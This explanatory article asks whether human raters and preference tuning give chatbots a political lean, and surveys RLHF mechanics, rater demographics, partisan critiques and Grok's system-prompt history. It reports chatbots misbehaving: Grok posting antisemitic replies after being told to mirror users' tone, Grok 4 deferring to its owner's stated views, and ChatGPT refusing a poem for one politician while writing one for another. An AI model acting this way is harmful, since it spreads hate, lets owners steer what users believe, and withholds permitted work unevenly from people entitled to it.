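# Do human raters give AI chatbots a political ideology, and do ideological, religious and neutral models avoid the problem?

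## How ratings shape a chatbot's answers

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. Companies build them by training a large language model on a huge amount of text and then adjusting it, partly based on judgements about which answers are better. Critics, mostly on the American right, say that the people who make those judgements push chatbots toward progressive views. Some of these critics have built chatbots that openly take a political position or draw on religious teaching, while others demand chatbots that take no side.

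In this dispute, a political lean means that a model's answers consistently favor one side, by some stated measure. Whether raters can produce a lean depends on how the model is trained, and ratings come fairly late in training.

### Before anyone rates an answer

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of documents to predict each next fragment of text from what came before. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of writing, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant, and it has picked up the errors and opinions in its documents along with the facts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason to train the model further. A developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers.

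Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on example conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still one of the fullest public accounts. It describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Paid contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

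These later stages take far less computing than the first. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the final tuning on ratings took 60. Yet contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. A small amount of late training can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, which is why the people who steer that training attract so much attention.

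### From ratings to a score

Preference tuning starts with raters comparing two or more answers to the same prompt and marking which is better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded several pairwise comparisons. Other projects use a sliding scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in early work with an eight-point scale, developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training. He adds that the winning answer may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

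No company can hire people to judge every answer a chatbot might give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% when the scores are equal and rises toward 100% as r(A) − r(B) grows. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the rule fits the recorded choices as closely as possible.

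Some subjects hardly need raters, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) attributes errors in what such a program rewards to bad specification, but attributes a tilt in a reward model built from preferences to the people who gave the feedback. For most political questions, the reward has to come from preferences.

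### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers add a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers become less like those it gave before this stage, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score can start producing text that the reward model wasn't trained to score.

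If the algorithm runs to its ideal end point, the result has a simple form:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Base probability is how likely the answer was before this stage, usually in the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. β (beta) multiplies the reward, so a larger β gives the ratings more weight relative to the starting model. Shapira and colleagues use β this way, as do Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse, so their β of 0.1 is a β of 10 in the formula above.

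An invented example shows what the formula does. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or 0.405. Tuning then multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.405 × β), which is 1.5 to the power β. If A and B are the only possible answers, the tuned model gives A this often:

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 20% |
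|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, it reproduces the raters' split exactly. At β = 5, a modest majority among raters becomes a strong preference in the chatbot, even if nobody intends it.

The second column shows the effect of the starting model. Ratings that raise A to 88% from an even start raise it only to 65% when the model began by favouring B. An answer that the model originally gave one time in a thousand would still come up less than 1% of the time at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the shift depends on both the reward gap and how undecided the model was beforehand, so a model that nearly always answered one way barely changes. The formula also implies that raters who split 50 to 50 leave the odds unchanged, so a balanced panel would preserve any lean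 the model already had.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β at the equivalent of 10 to 100, and InstructGPT's works out at 50. They calculate that with β = 10 and a model equally likely to give either answer before training, an 80 to 20 majority among raters yields the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. This figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in practice, because it assumes that the reward model has captured the split perfectly and that the algorithm has fully converged. Shapira and colleagues note that the standard algorithm only approximates the formula, and only when it runs close to convergence.

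*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works through a 51 to 49 split in preferences and finds that, without the penalty, maximising reward leaves the model giving only the majority's answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this effect preference collapse.

Real prompts have many possible answers, and a high β favours the highest-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with very high scores can move the model in one direction even when the average score favours the opposite direction. They were studying sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, but the mathematics applies to any trait that can be identified in an answer, including political slant.

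Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the tuned-model formula to express the reward as a function of how much more likely the tuned model is than the starting model to produce an answer. They put that expression into the Bradley-Terry rule. The normalising term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving an ordinary training objective that raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler code and steadier training among the method's advantages. DPO changes little for the political argument, because the ideal end point is the same and still depends on the same raters' choices.

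### Where a value judgement can enter

Ratings are one way in for somebody's values, and there are several others:

- The choice of documents for pretraining. Developers filter what they collect, and a filter for "toxic" text needs a view of what is toxic. The choice has a long reach, because even reward models inherit values from the base models underneath them, as Christian and colleagues found.
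- The example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Whoever writes them decides what a good reply to a touchy question sounds like, before any comparison takes place.
- The selection of raters, including the languages, countries and hiring tests a company uses.
- The rating guidelines, meaning the written instructions on what counts as a good answer. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instruction to reward "epistemic humility" was partly to blame.
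- The treatment of disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, observe that reward models learn to predict the majority's label, while developers often drop or play down the items on which raters disagree most.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. It works without any retraining.

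The system prompt can have a sizeable effect. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, tests its models on pairs of requests written from opposing political viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on the company's website, where the system prompt asks for even-handed engagement.

Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Favouring the majority is a sensible way to correct errors if those researchers are right, but it suppresses the minority's view if the disagreement reflects a real difference in values. Slocum and colleagues propose a variant of the training that can preserve an 80 to 20 split, though in their tests quality began to fall as they approached full proportionality.

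Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters have settled preferences. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, they compared pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning and found that scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of the pairs. This result suggests that raters do not consistently impose an ideology, at least on matters they have thought little about. It does not rule out a consistent influence on subjects where people hold firm views.

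### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them on which texts were sensitive, a label that covered anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, including political material. They also compared each candidate's rankings with their own and graded the candidates' replies to delicate prompts. The rough pass mark for agreement was 75%.

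Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results don't give party or ideology, so they don't show how these raters would have voted, but a pool with so few Americans doesn't fit well with the idea that American activists were in control. A company's outlook probably influenced the model more through the screening test and the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model also followed their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

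The published instructions for raters, which come from the final evaluation, mix facts and values. In one example, raters are told that an answer should not state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison, a claim that can be checked against the record. Raters are also told to favor answers that avoid "biased language against a particular group", but people with different politics will disagree about what counts as biased. The company also decided which qualities mattered most. It told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

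Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, though most comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs. A separate group, who had not taken a screening test or produced any of the training data, preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This suggests that the model had not simply learned the particular tastes of the original 40 people. But only 7.7% of the prompts used for the reward model called for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement, so we can infer little about politics from agreement over the whole set.

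Since 2022, collecting human ratings has become an industry. Lambert describes contracts worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, under which a vendor organises the workforce, agrees detailed instructions with the buyer and delivers data in weekly batches. Companies also gather votes from their own users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers side by side, though they do not always train on them. The workers who rate answers are called annotators, labelers or, at xAI, the maker of Grok, tutors. The instructions xAI gives its tutors have become part of the dispute over chatbots' politics.

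Models now do some of the rating as well. A developer gives a language model a written rubric and asks it which answer fits better. This removes the individual worker's taste, but the ratings still depend on the value judgements in the rubric and on whatever outlook the rating model acquired in its own training. Anthropic's central text is a long public document, *Claude’s Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say plays "a crucial role in our training process". Crowd workers still help through "preference selection", according to the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy documents. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and machine work in the latest models is unknown.

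Companies disclose very little else about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items, including the instructions given to people who produce data and those workers' pay and location. The average score fell from 58 a year earlier to about 41, and training data was one of the most opaque areas. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing the sources of its human data, its instructions to workers, or their pay and location. The company had published rating instructions in earlier research, but the assessors could not tell whether it still used them.

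Even among openly released models, Lambert knows of none, as of 2026, that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. An outsider who suspects the raters of biasing a current commercial chatbot therefore cannot read their instructions or find out their politics, and has to rely on the chatbot's answers or on experiments with models whose ratings are available.

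## The case that raters impose an ideology

Outsiders could not read the raters' instructions, so critics inferred bias in the training from the chatbots' answers. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Elon Musk tweeted, "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." TIME reported the tweet as part of a campaign against "woke AI". "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views, especially on race and gender. In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that one path to "AI dystopia" is "to train AI to be deceptive" (Zahn, 2023, *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*).

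Musk's concern is partly about safety. He argues that a model that learns to say false things for political reasons has learned to deceive. David Sacks, a former White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the same argument in May 2026, saying that if developers teach AI to lie, "the AI can lie to us about what it's doing" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*). Sacks had earlier complained that the term "woke AI" trivializes the problem. He prefers "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that "rewrites history in real time" to suit the people in power (DeSoto, *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*).

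President Trump wrote the charge into federal policy in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order argues that "ideological biases or social agendas" in a model distort its accuracy. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include suppressing facts about race or sex and manipulating who appears in a model's output. It gives three examples without naming a company: one model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races, and a third said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

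None of these statements mentions raters, but David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, did mention them. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. He listed several possible causes: the training text, the raters, the instructions to the raters, and design choices by OpenAI's staff. He did not choose among them, and he said in Campus Reform's *Q+A* that nobody outside OpenAI could know the source for sure.

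The most direct support for suspecting raters came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether a model's bias could be separated from its makers'. "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters," Altman answered, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He called the selection of raters "the part that we understand the least well" and said that OpenAI was still working out how to get a representative sample. He also agreed, "100%", that a company's employees can affect a system's bias. Altman did not say which way the raters leaned, or that OpenAI had measured it, so his remarks are evidence only of a risk that the company took seriously.

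### The argument in five steps

Put together from these statements, the case against the raters runs as follows:

1. The people who rate answers do not represent the public that uses the chatbot.
2. Their politics affect which answers they mark as helpful or harmful.
3. The reward model learns this pattern from their ratings.
4. Tuning spreads the pattern to topics that nobody rated.
5. Companies do not tell users, who take the answers to be neutral.

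Raters can be unrepresentative, as InstructGPT's contractors were, without being progressive. *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (Levin, 2023) says that most of ChatGPT's testers were Kenyan workers at an outsourcing firm, some earning as little as $1.32 an hour. Levin argues that they could not have taught the model "nuanced views about intersectional feminism" even if they had tried. OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT raters found a different mix of nationalities, but it also included few Americans.

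The argument depends mostly on its second step. Fridman doubted that a rater's background tells us much, because someone from a group with predictable views may still be good at imagining how others see things. Altman replied that he often asks people in interviews to make the best case for a belief they reject, and that many seem unwilling even to try. Neither had data. Rozado's tests of OpenAI's moderation system, a model that flags hateful text, are more relevant. The system flagged derogatory comments about women more often than identical comments about men, and comments about liberals more often than the same ones about conservatives. This is what we would expect if judgements of harm were political. But we can't tell from the tests whether the differences came from the people who labelled examples, the company's policy or the underlying model.

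The evidence that reward models lean left is stronger. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared the scores that openly released reward models gave to paired left-wing and right-wing statements. The left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models, although those models also differed in their training data. This fits the argument that raters impose an ideology but doesn't prove it, because the lean could also come from the base models on which the reward models were built.

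An experiment by Rozado supports the fourth step. He fine-tuned a close relative of ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer right-leaning answers, along with machine-written rephrasings. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, cost under $300 in computing and gave right-leaning answers on quizzes he had kept out of the training. A small amount of slanted material can therefore shift answers to new questions. But Rozado's examples were all political, whereas raters spend most of their time on recipes, emails and code, so any political slant in their ratings must be much more diluted.

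When Rozado asked ChatGPT about its own politics, it mostly answered that it had none and was giving neutral, factual information. He considers this a fault because a system that takes sides on questions of value should not present itself as neutral. His objection would apply even if raters did not cause ChatGPT's political leanings.

### Four different claims

People who blame raters for a chatbot's ideology are often expressing a broader suspicion about how companies make chatbots. That suspicion involves at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

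| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Remedy if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters act on their own politics | The lean changes when raters with other politics apply the same guidelines | The lean stays the same whoever rates | Recruit different raters |
| Guidelines written by company staff carry the politics | The same raters produce a different lean under rewritten guidelines | Rewriting the guidelines changes nothing | Publish and revise the guidelines |
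| The training text carries the politics | The base model already leans the same way | The base model is balanced or leans the other way | Change the text, or tune against the lean |
| Companies intend the lean | Internal documents or testimony show staff asking for it | Staff try to remove the lean and it persists | Disclosure, purchasing rules or competition |

More than one claim can be true, but a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may have no effect. If the lean comes from the training text, for instance, even a perfectly balanced panel of raters would not remove it.

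The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said AI designers have been "building a censorship machine" from the outset and that "it's 100 percent intentional", according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative monitoring group. He also said that AI companies "were born woke" and that most of their employees agree with "that side of things", UnHerd (2024) reported. But employees' politics are weak evidence of a plan. People who mostly agree with each other can write one-sided guidelines while trying to be fair, because nobody objects. Altman described that danger when he said OpenAI tries to avoid the "groupthink bubble" of San Francisco.

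Guidelines could tilt a model even if the people writing them had little or no political bias. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of tuning, making a model helpful, honest and harmless, overlap heavily with left-wing principles. If so, a company could hire a politically balanced panel of raters, forbid partisan judgements and still produce a left-leaning chatbot. The argument depends on which traits one assigns to each side, and few conservatives would agree that honesty is a distinctly left-wing principle. The argument is more plausible for harmlessness, since people disagree politically about what counts as harm.

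Rozado argues that the training text contributes to the left lean because it draws heavily on news organizations and universities, where most professionals lean left. But an early comparison gave reason to suspect the raters instead. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, the researcher Shibani Santurkar reported that base models, which are trained only on internet text, tended toward the views of conservative, poorer and less educated people, while models refined with human feedback tended toward those of liberal, richer and more educated people. Later evidence was mixed. Rozado's own tests of base models were inconclusive in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a left lean in base models too, though a milder one.

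### The poems and the pictures

In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT for a poem praising Donald Trump, it replied that it could only "provide neutral and informative answers", but it wrote one praising Joe Biden, Fortune (2023) reported. Levin adds that the Biden poem called him a "champion of the working class". Critics were right to call this a double standard, since the two requests differed only in the politician's name.

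The polite refusal, with its appeal to neutrality, is typical of a tuned assistant, so the training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either partisan raters or one-sided guidelines could have produced the poems. OpenAI later changed the behavior, which fits poorly with a settled plan to favor Democrats, though a company might also retreat because it got caught. By June 2023, Levin could get admiring verse about Trump from GPT-4. Altman told Fridman that ChatGPT had been "too biased and will always be", in the sense that no version will ever satisfy everyone.

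Levin proposes a cause that doesn't require partisan raters. On far-right forums, racial slurs and threats appear alongside praise of Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. Far-left extremists, in his account, usually write more cautiously. When raters teach a model to avoid toxic language, it also learns to avoid whatever tends to appear near that language, including ordinary conservative opinions. The lean would then come from the training text combined with a guideline against toxicity that most people would accept.

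The mechanism is plausible, but Levin's main evidence for it is weak. He relies on ChatGPT's own explanation that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", but a chatbot has no record of its training to look up and can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. A developer could test the idea by tuning one base model twice, with and without the toxicity ratings, and comparing the two versions' political answers.

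The second famous episode came in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of George Washington as a black man. Trump's order describes what appears to be the same episode, with popes and Vikings also altered, and attributes it to training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy. The training data is unlikely to have caused this, because nearly every existing picture of Washington shows a white man. The same change across such different subjects suggests a general rule for varying the race and sex of people in images, which somebody at the company presumably chose.

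The Gemini episode is therefore good evidence that staff write their values into a system's rules. It also supports a limited version of the claim about intent, because Google's staff probably meant to diversify pictures of people, which is different from meaning to falsify history. It provides very little evidence about how raters judge written answers. Sacks connects the episode to an executive order by President Biden that, he says, promoted DEI values in AI models. If he is right, government pressure was part of the cause.

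The "misgender" answer in Trump's order resembles another early case, described in The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. A journalist at the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* reported a ChatGPT answer that uttering a racial slur is never morally permissible. Both answers seem to apply a rule against offensive language without weighing the alternative. Either raters or guidelines could produce this by penalizing offence every time and rarely presenting a case where something worse was at stake.

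### Doubts on the right, and the same fear on the left

Not everyone in conservative circles accepts the charge. Levin's article appeared in *The American Mind*, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, though he calls himself a "friendly critic" of the right, not a member. He says OpenAI told its testers to avoid partisan judgements, and he called the skew that remained in mid-2023 "very mild". When the conservative site Liberty Nation covered Rozado's work, it asked whether the lean might be "an accidental byproduct" of training. Rozado wants chatbots to stay neutral on most questions of value, and he presented RightWingGPT as a warning about how cheaply anyone can build a political echo chamber.

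*How Chatbots became Political* describes a complaint from liberals, who notice that AI output is often not diverse enough because models overproduce whatever was most common in their training data. In this view, a rule for varying the people in pictures corrects a bias, and removing the rule brings the bias back. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a briefing on Trump's order, quotes the chair of the congressional DEI caucus on "coordinated attacks" by "those who fear progress".

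The larger fear is that political pressure will push models to the right, and nothing in the five-step argument rules this out. Conservative raters or guidelines could affect a model in the same way, and RightWingGPT shows that the technique works in that direction. Sacks's definition of Orwellian AI, which includes rewriting history for the people in power, applies equally to a Republican government that uses its purchasing power to change what chatbots say. When Fridman asked Altman about outside pressure in 2023, Altman said he would "both worry about it and want it", because a few people in a San Francisco bubble should not make all these decisions, and society cannot have a say without putting some pressure on the companies.

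## Models built to hold a declared political line

One answer to the charge of hidden bias is to build a chatbot with an open political position. The argument for this starts from a premise that many people on both sides accept, that training always builds in somebody's values. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn: "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences." If so, a company that calls its model neutral is hiding its choices, while stating its outlook would at least let users allow for it, as readers of an opinion magazine do.

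Another argument for these models is that they give users a choice. If several chatbots hold different positions and their makers say so, no single company's staff decides what everyone hears. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell asks whether we would prefer companies to be "explicitly ideological and honest about it" or to "maintain the fiction of neutrality".

All this assumes that the company describes its model's position accurately and that the model's answers reliably reflect it. The best-documented test case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

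### What Musk promises

xAI announced Grok in November 2023. It advertised "a rebellious streak" and a willingness to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, Fortune (2023) reported. Musk does not call Grok conservative. He has promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, and his usual label is "maximally truth-seeking". xAI also claims "political neutrality", as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* notes. "Anti-woke" describes what Musk opposes, and commentators often treat it as Grok's official position.

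Grok is only partly a declared-value model, meaning one whose maker openly commits it to an outlook. Musk's politics are public, but he presents the answers he wants from Grok as accurate, not as one outlook among several. A chatbot sold as conservative would match its label if it gave a conservative view of abortion. Musk sells Grok as truth-seeking, so its answers have to be right, and it is unclear what being right would involve on a question of values like abortion. Snoswell calls Musk's approach more honest than that of his competitors, because we can see his influence, but also more deceptive, because he claims objectivity.

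### New guidelines for the tutors

xAI kept the usual method of rating answers and changed what its raters, the tutors, looked for. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the tutors' instructions, which Snoswell summarizes. xAI asked tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its onboarding documents said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In, drawing on the same reporting, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

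The rule about merit makes sense for a question such as whether vaccines contain microchips, but political arguments are often about whether the other side has any merit. A tutor who sees no merit in the case for affirmative action could follow the guidelines and mark down an answer that presents it fairly. A progressive rater could use the same rule against the case for immigration limits.

xAI's approach makes most sense if guidelines carry a chatbot's politics, whoever the raters are. But a list of progressive topics to challenge, with no matching list for the other side, is the kind of one-sided guideline that critics suspect at other companies.

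In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people in this workforce, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reported that the company was shrinking its group of generalists and said it would expand its specialist tutors by "10X". It was still hiring people with knowledge of fields such as medicine and finance. Neither report connects the dismissals to politics, but they may have changed who judges political answers, since someone hired for expertise in finance was not chosen for skill at judging a reply about gender.

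Users also supply ratings. xAI's privacy policy allows the company to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use them to improve its service, but according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the company does not directly explain what role such data play in training.

### Steering by system prompt

Most of the visible changes to Grok's politics came from its system prompt, which xAI can rewrite in minutes. The chronology below combines accounts by Czopek and The Decoder.

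| Date in 2025 | What changed in the prompt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok is to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Users discover the line and xAI withdraws it |
| May | Grok is to give a set response on a political topic | Grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes |
| July 4–6 | Grok is to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Some answers move right, and on July 8 Grok posts antisemitic messages |
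| July 11 | Grok is to be more independent and not "blindly trust" mainstream media | More answers move right |
| July 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers | |

xAI disowned the first two changes. After the February episode, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not absorbed xAI's culture, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in it. In May the company spoke of an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Even if both explanations are true, they show that one employee could alter what a chatbot told the public about politics, and that in February the change favored the company's owner.

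The July changes were official. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. Snoswell notes that outsiders do not know whether xAI used any of the replies. On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Fortune (2025) reported that soon afterward Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

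On July 8 an account using the name Cindy Steinberg posted that children killed by flooding at a Christian camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok responded by associating Jewish surnames with "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it also adopted the name "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time.

People first suspected the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). After investigating, xAI instead blamed a set of old instructions that an update had accidentally restored for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Engineers ran ablations, removing parts one at a time to see what changed, and traced the behavior to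 three lines, which are reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

Only one of those lines is political. A chatbot that copies the tone of whatever it answers will reply hatefully to hateful messages, whatever its politics, which fits Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The episode suggests that the wish to offend the politically correct also contributed, since xAI found in its own experiments that the political line was among the causes, but it does not show that an anti-woke position by itself makes a chatbot behave like a Nazi.

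The episode also weakened xAI's claim to openness. Babuschkin had written that the company leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see Grok's instructions. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. Anyone who relied on the published version would have been misled about the instructions in force. Willison attributes the omission to a manual publishing process and recommends automating it.

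A new version, Grok 4, came out on July 9 with a different problem. xAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Willison, that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said to match the company's view. The company added an instruction to base answers on Grok's "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. By xAI's account, the model had inferred on its own that its owner's views mattered. A chatbot with web access can therefore pick up a political line even if its developer never writes one down.

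### How far the answers moved

The New York Times published the most careful press analysis of these changes in 2025. Reporters used Grok's developer interface (API) to ask it 41 political questions from the University of Chicago research organization NORC. They added system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which let them recreate earlier versions, according to The Decoder. Because the reporters varied the prompts, the results show a lot about the effect of prompts and much less about the effect of tutors.

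By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times reproduced by FlowingData (2025). This counts against the idea that Musk can simply make the chatbot share his views. Prompts that denounce media bias evidently move answers to the right on some topics but not on others, including several that matter most to critics of "woke" AI.

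Individual answers still changed sharply. When reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics. The July version said that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Between the two versions, Musk promised to fix Grok after it told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Grok's two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about the number of incidents and the other is about how deadly they are. A truth-seeking chatbot would presumably have given both figures.

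In another case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favorite subject of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The comparison most relevant to raters is with Grok's business version, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok" because it runs without these editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, in line with ChatGPT and Gemini. If the tutors' guidelines had given the underlying model a firmly right-wing outlook, these answers should have shown it. The guidelines may still have had some effect, because nobody outside xAI knows how the model would have answered without them. But the public chatbot's move to the right in mid-2025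 came mainly from a few sentences of instruction.

Musk came to blame the training text for some of the difficulty. On July 13 he wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative, that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense, because "the right doesn't write very much". This explanation differs from the charge that rival companies train their models to lie. If he is right, a developer with no progressive agenda would still start with a left-leaning model.

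### Grok in late 2026

More than a year later, Grok strongly favored Republicans in one test. On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 three times whom to vote for in each of 479 US races. It allowed web search and told the model not to hedge. Among the answers that chose a major-party candidate, 952 of 1,038, or 92%, named the Republican, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). Grok declined to choose 375 times, and Republicans received about two thirds of all 1,437 answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol favored Democrats just as heavily.

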